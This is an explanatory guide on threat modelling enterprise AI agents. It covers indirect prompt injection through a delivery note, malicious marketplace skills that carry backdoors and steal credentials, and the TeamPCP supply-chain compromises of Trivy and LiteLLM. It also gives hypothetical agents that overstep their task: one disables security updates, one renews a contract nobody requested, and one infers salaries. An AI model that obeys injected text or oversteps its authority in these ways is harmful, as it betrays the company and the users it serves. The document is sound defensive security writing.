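# Threat modelling AI agents as privileged third-party dependencies in the enterprise

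## What an AI agent is and what a threat model does

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to pursue a goal. Besides producing text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can query a database, send an email or run a shell command, and it uses the results to choose its next step. The term has no agreed definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as any system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

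AI agents concern security teams because they act inside a company with the company's own rights, while outside suppliers provide much of what determines their behaviour. Threat modelling means working out in advance what can go wrong with a system and what to do about it.

An online retailer's support agent can illustrate both what an AI agent is and what a threat model does. When a customer writes to ask where an order is, the agent looks up the order, checks the courier's tracking data and replies by email. This simple job needs every kind of part that a more powerful agent has.

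### The parts of an agent

The model receives text and returns text. It often runs on a supplier's servers, and it cannot change an order on its own.

The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. It determines what text the model receives and carries out the model's tool calls. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that a harness does not inherently isolate anything. Isolation depends on where the harness runs and on the controls around it.

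A tool is any function the agent can call. The support agent has one tool to look up an order, one to query the courier and one to send an email. It reaches the courier's tool through a connector, an integration that exposes an outside service's tools. Connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for this purpose. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, argues that MCP makes tool integration a supply-chain problem because independent parties write and distribute the tools. Public registries already hold tens of thousands of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through MCP.

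Memory is the information an agent keeps between sessions, such as a customer's preference for evening deliveries. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, warns that malicious text in memory can keep influencing the agent long after it arrived, and that weak isolation can let one user's stored data affect another's session.

Finally, the agent has credentials, the keys and tokens that the order system and the mail server check before they accept a call. A valid credential gives the agent access to a system but doesn't determine which actions the company has authorised there. For example, the token that lets the support agent read one customer's order may well let it read every customer's orders.

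### One request through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The support agent could work the same way.

The harness first builds a prompt, the full text the model will process. The prompt contains the retailer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email. In Codex, each message in the prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

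The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the order lookup and supplies the order number. The request is only text, made up of a function name and its arguments. The harness makes the actual call, using its credential, and appends the order record to the prompt. It sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now requests the courier's tracking data. On the third pass the model requests an email to the customer, and on the fourth it returns a final message, which ends the turn.

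The model produced that sequence at run time. Nobody at the retailer had written it down, and a different email would have led to a different sequence. This request took three tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

Some details of the loop matter for security. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so text from the first tool result stays in the model's input at least until the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. Codex applies its sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) only to its own shell tool, and leaves tools from MCP servers to enforce their own guardrails. An MCP server can also change the list of tools it offers during a conversation.

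### Why any text can steer the model

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. Control commands travelled on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a signalling system that moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. The system became standard in the 1980s.

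Databases got a comparable remedy for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and a poorly written application passes them on as part of a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database never interprets the input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is dangerous for engineers to expect the same remedy for language models. His reason is that a language model takes in a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, each encoded as a number) and predicts the next one, and instructions and data are both just tokens in that sequence.

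The roles in a prompt do not change this. They mark which text the model should weigh more heavily, and developers train models to respect that ranking, which makes it less likely that the model will follow a stray sentence. But David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have it. The retailer's instructions and a stranger's email therefore differ only in how much they influence the model, and that difference is hard to predict.

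Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it into the system (direct injection) or leave it in a web page, document or tool result that the agent will later retrieve (indirect injection). David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate for interview.

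The support agent is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Suppose the retailer's checkout page has a free-text box for delivery notes. A fraudster enters a fake order from the support manager to email out other customers' addresses, and later asks the agent where the parcel is. The lookup tool returns the record, including the note, and the harness appends it to the prompt. All the software has worked as intended. The model may well ignore the note, but the retailer cannot rely on that.

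How much damage an attack can do depends on the tools the agent has. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. That judgement is about the model, so the software around it could still provide protection. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such design, CaMeL, in which an interpreter outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from and uses that information to enforce policy.

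### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by a group of practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, although some specialists also use the word for the attacker.

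Most modern methods follow four questions that Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024) explains why he chose their exact wording in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

He begins with "What are we working on?" rather than "What are we building?" because the second question would imply an analysis of the whole system, including the finished parts. He also wants each team to be explicit about its own perspective. The advice suits agents, since the retailer did not build the model and cannot alter it. The retailer is working on the instructions, connections and permissions it has put around the model, which it can change.

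The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack keeps the wording loose so that both executives and engineers can answer. Mnemonics such as STRIDE can structure the search, but people can take part without one. For an agent, the answers should include mistakes as well as attacks, since the support agent might send one customer's details to another without an attacker being involved.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" in four ways: by mitigating the risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it. Shostack adds that a threat model may show what a team should not do, and gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents the company never uses again. The retailer might likewise decide that its support agent does not need a refund tool.

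The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers both the quality of the analysis and whether it was worth the effort. In the Manifesto, the question is whether the job was "good enough". Shostack accepts that this wording helps beginners, but he thinks it distracts from long-term questions, such as whether incidents and penetration-test findings fall over time. With agents, the answer can also become outdated quickly, because a supplier may change a model or a tool after the review. OpenAI recommends recording clear triggers for a re-review in the threat model.

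### A diagram of the support agent

Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between outside parties, processes and data stores. Threat modellers add trust boundaries, the points where data, instructions or authority pass between parties that are not equally trusted. An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or corruption would hurt the company; the retailer's assets include its customer records, its mail account and the agent's credentials. A principal is a person, service or agent to which the company grants rights and attributes actions. The customer is one principal, and OpenAI advises treating the agent as another, with an identity separate from any employee's.

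A diagram of the support agent has the harness in the middle. The customer is on the left, outside the company, with one arrow for the incoming email and another for the reply, which goes back through the mail server. The model is above the harness, on its supplier's servers, with the prompt going up and the model's output coming down. The order database and the agent's memory are on the right, inside the company. The courier's MCP server is below the harness, outside the company.

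Trust boundaries now cross the arrows to the customer, the model supplier and the courier. A less obvious boundary lies between the harness and the order database. The retailer owns both, but the database holds every customer's records, and the harness acts on requests from a model that strangers can influence.

In a conventional application, each arrow into a process leads to code that determines what happens to the data. Here, the customer's email, the order record, the stored memory and the courier's answer all go into the same prompt, where the boundaries on the diagram no longer firmly separate them. The arrows leaving the harness therefore deserve at least as much attention as the arrows entering it.

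### Privileged third-party dependencies

A privileged third-party dependency is a component that a company did not build and does not fully control, but that runs with enough access to do serious harm. One example is remote-management software, which an IT department installs with administrator rights on laptops and servers so that staff can apply patches and run scripts from one console. The vendor writes the code, issues the updates and may also host the console. Anyone who gains control of the console or the update channel could run commands on all of those machines. The company usually does not have the vendor's source code and could not remove the risk by reading it, but it can limit where the software runs and what it may do, monitor it, and keep a way to switch it off.

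An agent can occupy the same position. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, shows how in two hypothetical scenarios.

One scenario is a traditional supplier failure, except that it involves agents. A company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets. The company gives the component broad access at start-up and never properly reviews its privileges. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on old authorisation decisions, the attacker can reach sensitive account functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

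In the other scenario, an agent that installs patches has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The newer element is that a request in ordinary language was enough. Conventional patching software with the same excessive access would need a script or a command to delete those logs.

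### How widely companies deploy agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted from 4 May to 8 June 2026. McKinsey asked respondents how far their organisations were using AI agents in each business function, and defined agents as systems based on foundation models that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

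Use within any single function is much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press reading of the same survey, puts it at 12 percent of all respondents for IT, 11 percent for knowledge management, 10 percent for software engineering and 3 percent for manufacturing. These figures are self-reported, and "scaling" does not indicate what rights the agents hold. The ranking is still a concern because IT, where administrator rights tend to be concentrated, comes first, while the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

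### The order of work

A threat model of an agent starts with a list of its parts, because the team can't assess a component it hasn't listed. The team then maps trust, meaning whom the agent acts for and which people and systems accept its actions as legitimate. Next, it traces the data from every source that might steer the model to every action that might do harm, and establishes what the agent's rights actually permit. The systematic search for threats comes after these steps, because searching an incomplete diagram tends to produce a generic list. The team then estimates how quickly each threat could do harm, to determine whether a person could step in first. It chooses controls last because they depend on that estimate, since human approval or an alert gives no protection if the action finishes first.

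## Should an agent be modelled as a supplier, an employee or a user?

Companies have separate procedures for suppliers, employees and customers who log in. An agent resembles all three, so how a team classifies it tends to determine who reviews it and what they check. A procurement team that treats the retailer's support agent as a purchase will ask for the vendor's audit reports, while an identity team will ask which account it runs under. Either team could finish its usual checklist without asking what a fraudster's delivery note might make the agent do.

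### Four classifications and their advocates

The supplier view treats an agent as a component bought from outside. Cognitive World's *Why Your AI Agent Deployment Is a Vendor Risk Decision*, an opinion article, argues that an agent with enterprise-level access is structurally the same as a software-as-a-service (SaaS) vendor. The article's test is whether the agent can reach regulated data, logs in with delegated credentials, works inside business systems, depends on subcontractors the company has not audited, or keeps its access after a pilot ends.

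Advocates of the supplier view disagree about how well existing practice handles agents. Cybersecurity Dive's *Understanding the failed gate*, a sponsored article, claims that third-party risk teams already ask the right questions and only need to widen what counts as a third party. Infosecurity Magazine's *When Agentic AI Becomes Your Riskiest Third Party* says that many of those teams still treat AI tools as standard software and ignore their autonomy. Either way, a team that models an agent as a supplier has to check where each component came from, who can update it, what the contract requires after a breach, and whether it has more rights than it needs.

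Others compare the agent to an insider, someone who already has legitimate access. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat* (2026), Instacart's chief information security officer, Mrityunjay Gautam, argues that companies cannot secure agents the way they secure software because agents also act on a person's behalf. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* combines the supplier and insider views and claims that the old categories have collapsed. Both companies sell identity security, so their papers establish little beyond the fact that people hold these positions.

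A team that treats the agent as an insider will monitor what it does and separate duties, so that no single person or agent can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Separation of duties is weaker with agents than with people, because two agents running on the same model may well both follow the same malicious text, while two employees are unlikely to fall for the same trick at the same moment.

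*AI Agents Security*, a blog post for software developers, argues for treating the agent as an extension of its user. The agent gets only the access of the person it represents, and the company treats it as an outsider even if its own engineers built it. To change anything, the agent must use the company's ordinary programming interface, which applies the usual business rules. This design would largely defeat the delivery-note attack. The support agent could not send the fraudster other customers' addresses, because the fraudster has no right to see them.

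Readers point out some limits in the comments under the post. An agent that reads product reviews could take instructions from a stranger's review and carry them out with the customer's rights. Inside a company, the user might be a bank representative or a developer with temporary access to live systems, whose own rights are enough to do serious harm. The author replies by separating risk to the user from risk to the system. A caller who tricks a grandmother into paying has not harmed her bank, but tricking the bank's teller would put the bank itself at risk. An agent that works for staff is more like the teller than the grandmother.

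The remaining option is to treat the agent as a non-human principal with its own identity and rights. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends this and suggests reviewing agents much like third-party integrations or privileged service accounts (the accounts that software uses to log in). It adds questions that those reviews may omit, such as whether the agent can chain actions across systems and whether anything limits its retries. A team that takes this view must check that it can tell which agent acted and for whom, and that it can withdraw one agent's rights without disabling anyone else's.

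### What the official guidance and OpenAI recommend

Six agencies from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance mainly covers agents based on large language models and is intended for readers in government, critical infrastructure and industry.

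The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more rights than it needs or an attacker takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways, deceive people or follow an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside parties, through which one failure can spread.
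- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is a strict test, and the retailer's support agent arguably fails it because it handles home addresses. The agencies also ask organisations to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent. They recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

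The agencies say that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, so organisations should manage AI security within existing cyber security frameworks. They also warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat, and they tell developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. A separate part of the guidance covers third-party components. The agencies use several comparisons without choosing between them.

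OpenAI leans towards treating an agent as an actor within the enterprise in its August 2026 guide, finding that this can be more useful than treating it only as a service. It finds that the largest difference from earlier threat modelling is how organisations think about agents when they apply traditional frameworks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the actor view, since it sells agents and this view directs attention to the permissions a customer grants. But it also keeps the supplier view, describing tools, connectors and skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) as a supply chain and suggesting that organisations ask outside vendors for their threat models and past security audits.

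Slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) state that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any software. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a NIST consultation on agents widely agreed that the threats were novel, and that established security principles still applied but needed adapting. These positions are compatible, because a company can keep its access controls and logs while changing its assumptions about the agent.

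### Where the supplier comparison holds

An agent shares four properties with a conventional supplier component such as remote-management software.

A company cannot fully inspect an agent or a conventional supplier's software. OpenAI accepts that parts of an agent's infrastructure may be opaque to the enterprise, and advises teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply. An agent's behaviour is harder to explain than conventional software, because a software vendor can usually answer a customer's question by consulting its source code, while models can behave in ways their creators did not foresee, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. A company can therefore learn more from a vendor questionnaire about how the supplier protects its servers than about what the model will do.

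Outsiders can also change both after the company has approved them. A connector that can only read data today may be able to write it after an update, so OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, noted in its response to the NIST consultation that the risk depends on where a tool runs. A locally installed tool stays at a version the user can inspect, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time, and the agent has no way to tell.

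The risk of inherited access rights also applies to agents. TechRadar's *Largest bank in the world issues stark security warning about technology* reports on an open letter in which Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, gave the example of an AI calendar service that connects to corporate email. He warned that even with read-only roles, a compromise of the service would give attackers access to confidential data. In a hypothetical case in the Five Eyes guidance, an attacker who compromises a low-risk tool inherits a procurement agent's rights and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under a trusted identity.

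Finally, the company and the supplier share responsibility, much as they do with SaaS. According to OpenAI, a provider that operates the whole agent platform is often responsible for securing the service and isolating customers from one another. The company still decides who may use the agent, which data it may reach and when it needs approval.

### Where the supplier comparison fails

Remote-management software runs the script an administrator gives it, whereas an agent chooses its own actions and can choose badly even when every component is genuine and up to date. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. For this reason, Gautam objects to securing agents through a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The list cannot show what an agent will decide to do, but OpenAI still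 recommends one for agents as evidence of what is running and where it came from.

Vetting suppliers also does little to stop attackers who are not suppliers. To misuse conventional software, an attacker usually has to compromise the vendor, steal a credential or find a flaw, but with an agent, sending an email may be enough. According to Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), what the self-hosted agent runtime OpenClaw executes depends on outside content and third-party capabilities that arrive while it runs, as well as on fixed application code. Tool suppliers also pose a different risk than before. Anthropic notes that a compromised tool can both run harmful code and return text that steers the model, and that traditional supply-chain frameworks do not account for the text.

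An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Anthropic describes an agent that is barred from the HR system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. It has permission to read every document it uses. Both cases are hypothetical, but agents have also exceeded their scope in practice.

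Such cases can fall outside a company's incident process. Anthropic points out that NIST defines a cybersecurity incident in terms of events "without lawful authority", whereas these agents used rights the company had given them. Microsoft made a similar objection, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's review of the responses to NIST.

Ordinary software can also do harm without an attacker, for instance when a faulty update crashes every laptop, but then the vendor has a defect to fix. Anthropic describes its own examples as failures in which nothing malfunctioned. That description favours a model supplier, because a customer may struggle to claim against a service that worked as specified. A contract therefore gives limited protection here. The gap in the frameworks is narrower than Anthropic suggested in March 2026, because the Five Eyes guidance published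 in May includes unintended behaviour among its five categories.

### What remains third-party in an agent built in-house

Suppose the retailer writes its own harness, runs it on its own servers and rents only the model. It controls the agent's instructions, credentials and approval rules. It also takes on work that a platform provider would otherwise do, such as keeping one customer's session separate from another's.

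The model remains third-party. Its supplier trained it, decides when to change it, and processes every prompt, including any customer data the prompt contains. The courier still runs its MCP server, and the harness probably contains other people's open-source libraries. If the retailer downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines, no model supplier would receive the prompts, and the version would change only when the retailer changed it. But someone else would still have trained the model, and it would still read strangers' emails.

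Building an agent in-house reduces the number of suppliers but does not make the agent trustworthy. A company that defined third-party risk by who wrote the code might exempt its own agent from review, even though the model that chooses the agent's actions came from outside.

### Which comparison to use

A team should choose the comparison to fit the question it is asking, and will usually need all of them for one agent.

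| Question | Treat the agent as | What to check for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change its behaviour without our agreement? | A supplier component | Model and connector versions, notice of changes, contract terms |
| What is the most this request should allow? | An extension of the user | The order lookup returns only that customer's orders |
| Which agent acted, and how do we stop it? | A distinct principal | It has its own identity, which the retailer can revoke separately |
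| What harm could it do with rights it legitimately holds? | An insider | The retailer monitors lookups and emails, and the agent cannot edit the logs |

An agent's rights should not exceed its user's, and should often be much narrower. For example, an agent that processes invoices for a finance manager does not need the manager's authority to sign contracts.

A threat model needs both the supplier view and the actor view because each covers failures that the other misses. If the retailer only vetted its suppliers, it could approve the model and the courier's server and still let the agent email one customer's address to another. If it only restricted the agent's actions, it might not notice that the courier had added a tool for cancelling deliveries until the agent used it.

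## Listing the agent's components and their suppliers

The retailer can notice that the courier has added a tool for cancelling deliveries only if it has a record of the tools the courier offered before. An inventory of the agent's components provides that record. It also shows which suppliers to question and lets the team check quickly whether the agent contains a component newly reported as compromised.

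### What to record

For each component, the team should record the supplier that made it, the operator that runs it, its version, its owner (the employee responsible for it), its expected effect and everyone who can change it. The supplier and the operator often differ, since a company can download an MCP server that someone else wrote and run it on its own machines.

OpenAI recommends recording the expected effect of each capability and the deployments that may use it. The entry should be specific enough to check later. For example, a reviewer can spot a new delete action if the entry says "reads issues and adds comments", but not if it only says "issue-tracker integration".

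The table shows a filled-in inventory for a hypothetical coding agent that fixes bugs in the retailer's website. It reads one private code repository, runs tests and opens draft pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only if a developer accepts them.

| Component | Supplier | Operator | Version on record | Owner | Expected effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
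| Model | Model company | Model company | Dated model version | Platform lead | Proposes code and tool calls | Model company |
| Harness | Open-source project | Retailer | Release number and file hash | Platform lead | Builds prompts, runs tool calls | Project maintainers, platform engineers |
| Repository connector | Code-hosting company | Code-hosting company | Saved copy of its tool list | Development lead | Reads one repository, opens draft pull requests | Code-hosting company, at any time |
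| Test-writing skill | Retailer | Retailer | Commit hash | Test lead | Tells the model how to write tests | Developers with write access to it |
| Model-routing package | Open-source project | Retailer | Release number and file hash | Platform lead | Sends prompts to the model | Project maintainers, platform engineers |
| Vulnerability scanner | Security company | Retailer | Commit hash | Security lead | Reads code, reports known flaws | Security company, pipeline administrators |
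| Memory store | Database company | Retailer | Release number and settings | Platform lead | Keeps notes between tasks | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads |
| Hosting service | Cloud company | Cloud company | Saved configuration | Infrastructure lead | Runs the harness in an isolated container | Cloud company, retailer's administrators |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents change. The retailer cannot hash the repository connector because the code runs on another company's servers. A saved copy of the tool list is the nearest substitute. The memory store's last column is easy to get wrong because, although only the retailer's staff administer the database, a stranger who writes a bug report may influence what the agent stores there.

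### Who runs which part

The coding agent above is enterprise-managed, meaning the company runs the agent and manages its credentials while a supplier provides the model. In a platform-managed deployment, the supplier also runs the harness. A hybrid deployment splits the work, for example when a supplier's harness calls connectors inside the company's network. OpenAI describes all three arrangements, and each gives the customer different controls and evidence.

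| Deployment | What the customer controls | Evidence it can collect itself | Evidence it must request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-managed | Execution environment, credentials, network access, tools | Harness, server and access logs; versions of everything except the model | How the supplier handles prompts and announces model changes |
| Platform-managed | Who may use the agent, what it may reach, when it needs approval | Logs from the company's own systems that the agent calls | Harness logs, component versions, proof that customers' data stays separate |
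| Hybrid | Its own connectors and gateways, and the rights it grants | Logs from those connectors and gateways | The same evidence about the supplier's harness |

The lack of harness logs matters most in an investigation. OpenAI says that access gateway logs can show what an agent attempted, while harness logs can often help explain why. A company that rents the whole platform should find out before an incident whether it can export the harness logs.

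Hybrid deployments can leave a component without an owner. OpenAI points out that a connector the customer manages remains the customer's responsibility even when a remote agent calls it, so the customer still has to patch it. Responsibility for stored credentials needs a similar split. A platform that holds them must protect them, and the customer must limit their permissions.

### Finding agents nobody registered

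An employee can connect an agent to company email without involving procurement, and a software vendor can add an agent to a product the company already uses. The team therefore has to search for agents as well as ask people to register them.

An agent needs a model, access to data and somewhere to run, and each of these usually leaves a record. Network logs show connections to model suppliers. The identity system lists the applications that employees have allowed to read their mail or files. Code repositories contain package lists and MCP configuration files, and expense claims may include model subscriptions. Each source is incomplete. For example, a model running on a laptop may never connect to a supplier, so it may not appear in the network logs, and an agent that works through an employee's browser can look like that employee in the access logs.

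The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly checking running agents against a trusted registry and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not listed. An unregistered agent with its own key would then stop working, which gives its owner a reason to register it. The rule would not block an agent that uses an employee's session.

Registration also has to be easy. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives. Its checklist includes an inventory of pilots as well as production agents, which is sensible because a pilot may already hold real credentials.

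### Malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace

Users of OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent runtime, can add skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi reported auditing all 2,857 skills there and finding 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign. Another company's analysis, Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026), dates the discovery to 1 February. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700. The malicious share had fallen from about 12 percent to about 8 percent, but the number of malicious skills had more than doubled. These figures count listings, not the agents that installed them.

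Most of the skills in the campaign had professional-looking documentation with instructions to install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and keys. The attackers did not need a flaw in OpenClaw. Many of the skills had names that people were likely to search for or mistype, including 29 that imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool and 17 that claimed to connect to Google's office applications. Instead of a fake prerequisite, two skills had a working market-search function with a hidden backdoor that opened during an ordinary search, and another posed as a weather tool while sending the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

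ClawHub responded by adding two scanning services. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research team, then studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One file began with a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of filler, making it too large for many scanners to process. Another skill used the same prerequisite trick as the February campaign, and ClawHub's automated audit still passed it. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, so both investigators have a commercial interest in the problem, but they published file hashes and server addresses that others can check.

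A marketplace's approval is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. OpenAI advises companies to prefer skills they own, with known reviewers and dependencies, over uncurated downloads. An employee can review a skill quickly if it consists mostly of text.

### The TeamPCP compromises

The criminal group TeamPCP reached AI components through Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Companies often run Trivy in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish software.

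Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when the attackers exploited a misconfiguration to extract a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed that incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. On 19 March the attackers used them to publish a malicious release of Trivy and to move 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build pipelines.

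A version tag points to a particular state of the code, and someone with enough access can point it elsewhere. Pipelines that requested the same version as the day before received malicious code. It stole secrets and then ran the genuine scan, so the results looked normal. Aqua advises users to pin such components to a full commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. GitHub's "Immutable" badge appeared beside the altered tags, so it was no substitute for pinning.

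The attack then spread to LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets an application use models from different suppliers through one interface. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why their project was affected: its build steps shared one environment, its publishing credentials were stored there as long-lived secrets, and it had not pinned the version of the Trivy scanner. A compromised scanner could therefore read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

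On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. A company could have installed one without choosing to, because agent frameworks and MCP servers may depend on LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a valuable target because it often has access to several model suppliers' keys, as Sonatype's researchers explain in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

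Running the software in-house gave no protection by itself. Companies were at risk if they had installed an unpinned package during the attack. LiteLLM reports that customers of its hosted service were unaffected, as were those who ran its official container image, which pins its dependencies.

Three days later the group compromised a software kit for Telnyx's AI voice agents. According to Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026), the security company Endor Labs infers that the group most likely got in with credentials stolen through LiteLLM.

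Estimates of the campaign's reach measure different things. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that LiteLLM has more than 95 million monthly downloads, which indicates its popularity, not the number of victims. Dream's *TeamPCP* (2026) cites the incident-response company Mandiant's figure of over 1,000 SaaS environments affected by 24 March. In August, CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) identified more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines as potentially exposed, but cautioned that exposure is not confirmed compromise. Mandiant's figure is the closest to a count of victims, but it is second-hand and predates the Telnyx attack.

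The consequences outlasted the malicious packages. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP’s attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026) quotes Kenneth Hartman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, on a first confirmed ransomware deployment that used credentials from the campaign. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert issued on 2 July, lists cloud access tokens and other keys among the stolen data. An inventory should therefore note which secrets each component can read, including the scanners and build tools that are not in the agent's own code, so that the team knows which keys to replace if a component turns out to be malicious.

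The list should also record how the agent uses each supplier. In May another campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry, and of two on PyPI, including the official kit for the AI company Mistral. Paganini (2026), in *FBI*, a news report on the alert, attributes this campaign to TeamPCP and adds that it affected two OpenAI employees. LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral's models, but a later LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) explains that it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install the kit. An entry that read only "uses Mistral" would not have shown whether LiteLLM was exposed.

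A pinned component does not receive security fixes until someone updates it. Dholakia and Jaff plan a waiting period before each upgrade, so that problems have time to surface. A delay of one day would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting helps only if somebody else finds the problem first, and the team needs a way to skip the wait when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

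### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) usually lists each component's supplier, version and dependencies in a machine-readable format. SBOMs for AI also list models and their training datasets, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consult the US government's SBOM guidance when they buy agents.

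Such a list is most useful once someone has identified a bad component. On 24 March, a company with current SBOMs could have searched them for the two LiteLLM versions, including copies installed through another package. Otherwise, it would have had to search its systems. LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that do this by searching the build logs of every repository in an organisation.

A bill of materials cannot show that a component is safe. It would have listed the malicious LiteLLM release as accurately as the genuine one. If it recorded Trivy's component by version tag, the entry would have looked the same before and after the attack. Because a bill of materials describes what is installed, it can also miss anything an agent fetches while running, such as the "prerequisites" on ClawHub.

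The gap is larger for models, whose behaviour a company has to test with its own prompts and tools. OpenAI treats the bill of materials as one part of an agent's identity, alongside the running software, the task and often the session. The bill of materials lists the agent's components, while the other records link those components to the agent's actions.

### Changes after approval

Of the five skills Unit 42 found, one gave advice on financial products. Each time it ran, it downloaded a list of about 60 products from a website and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned commission. The publisher could change the agent's advice by editing that list, without touching the installed skill. Anyone reviewing the skill's files would have found the download, but they couldn't have detected later changes to the advice by checking whether those files had changed.

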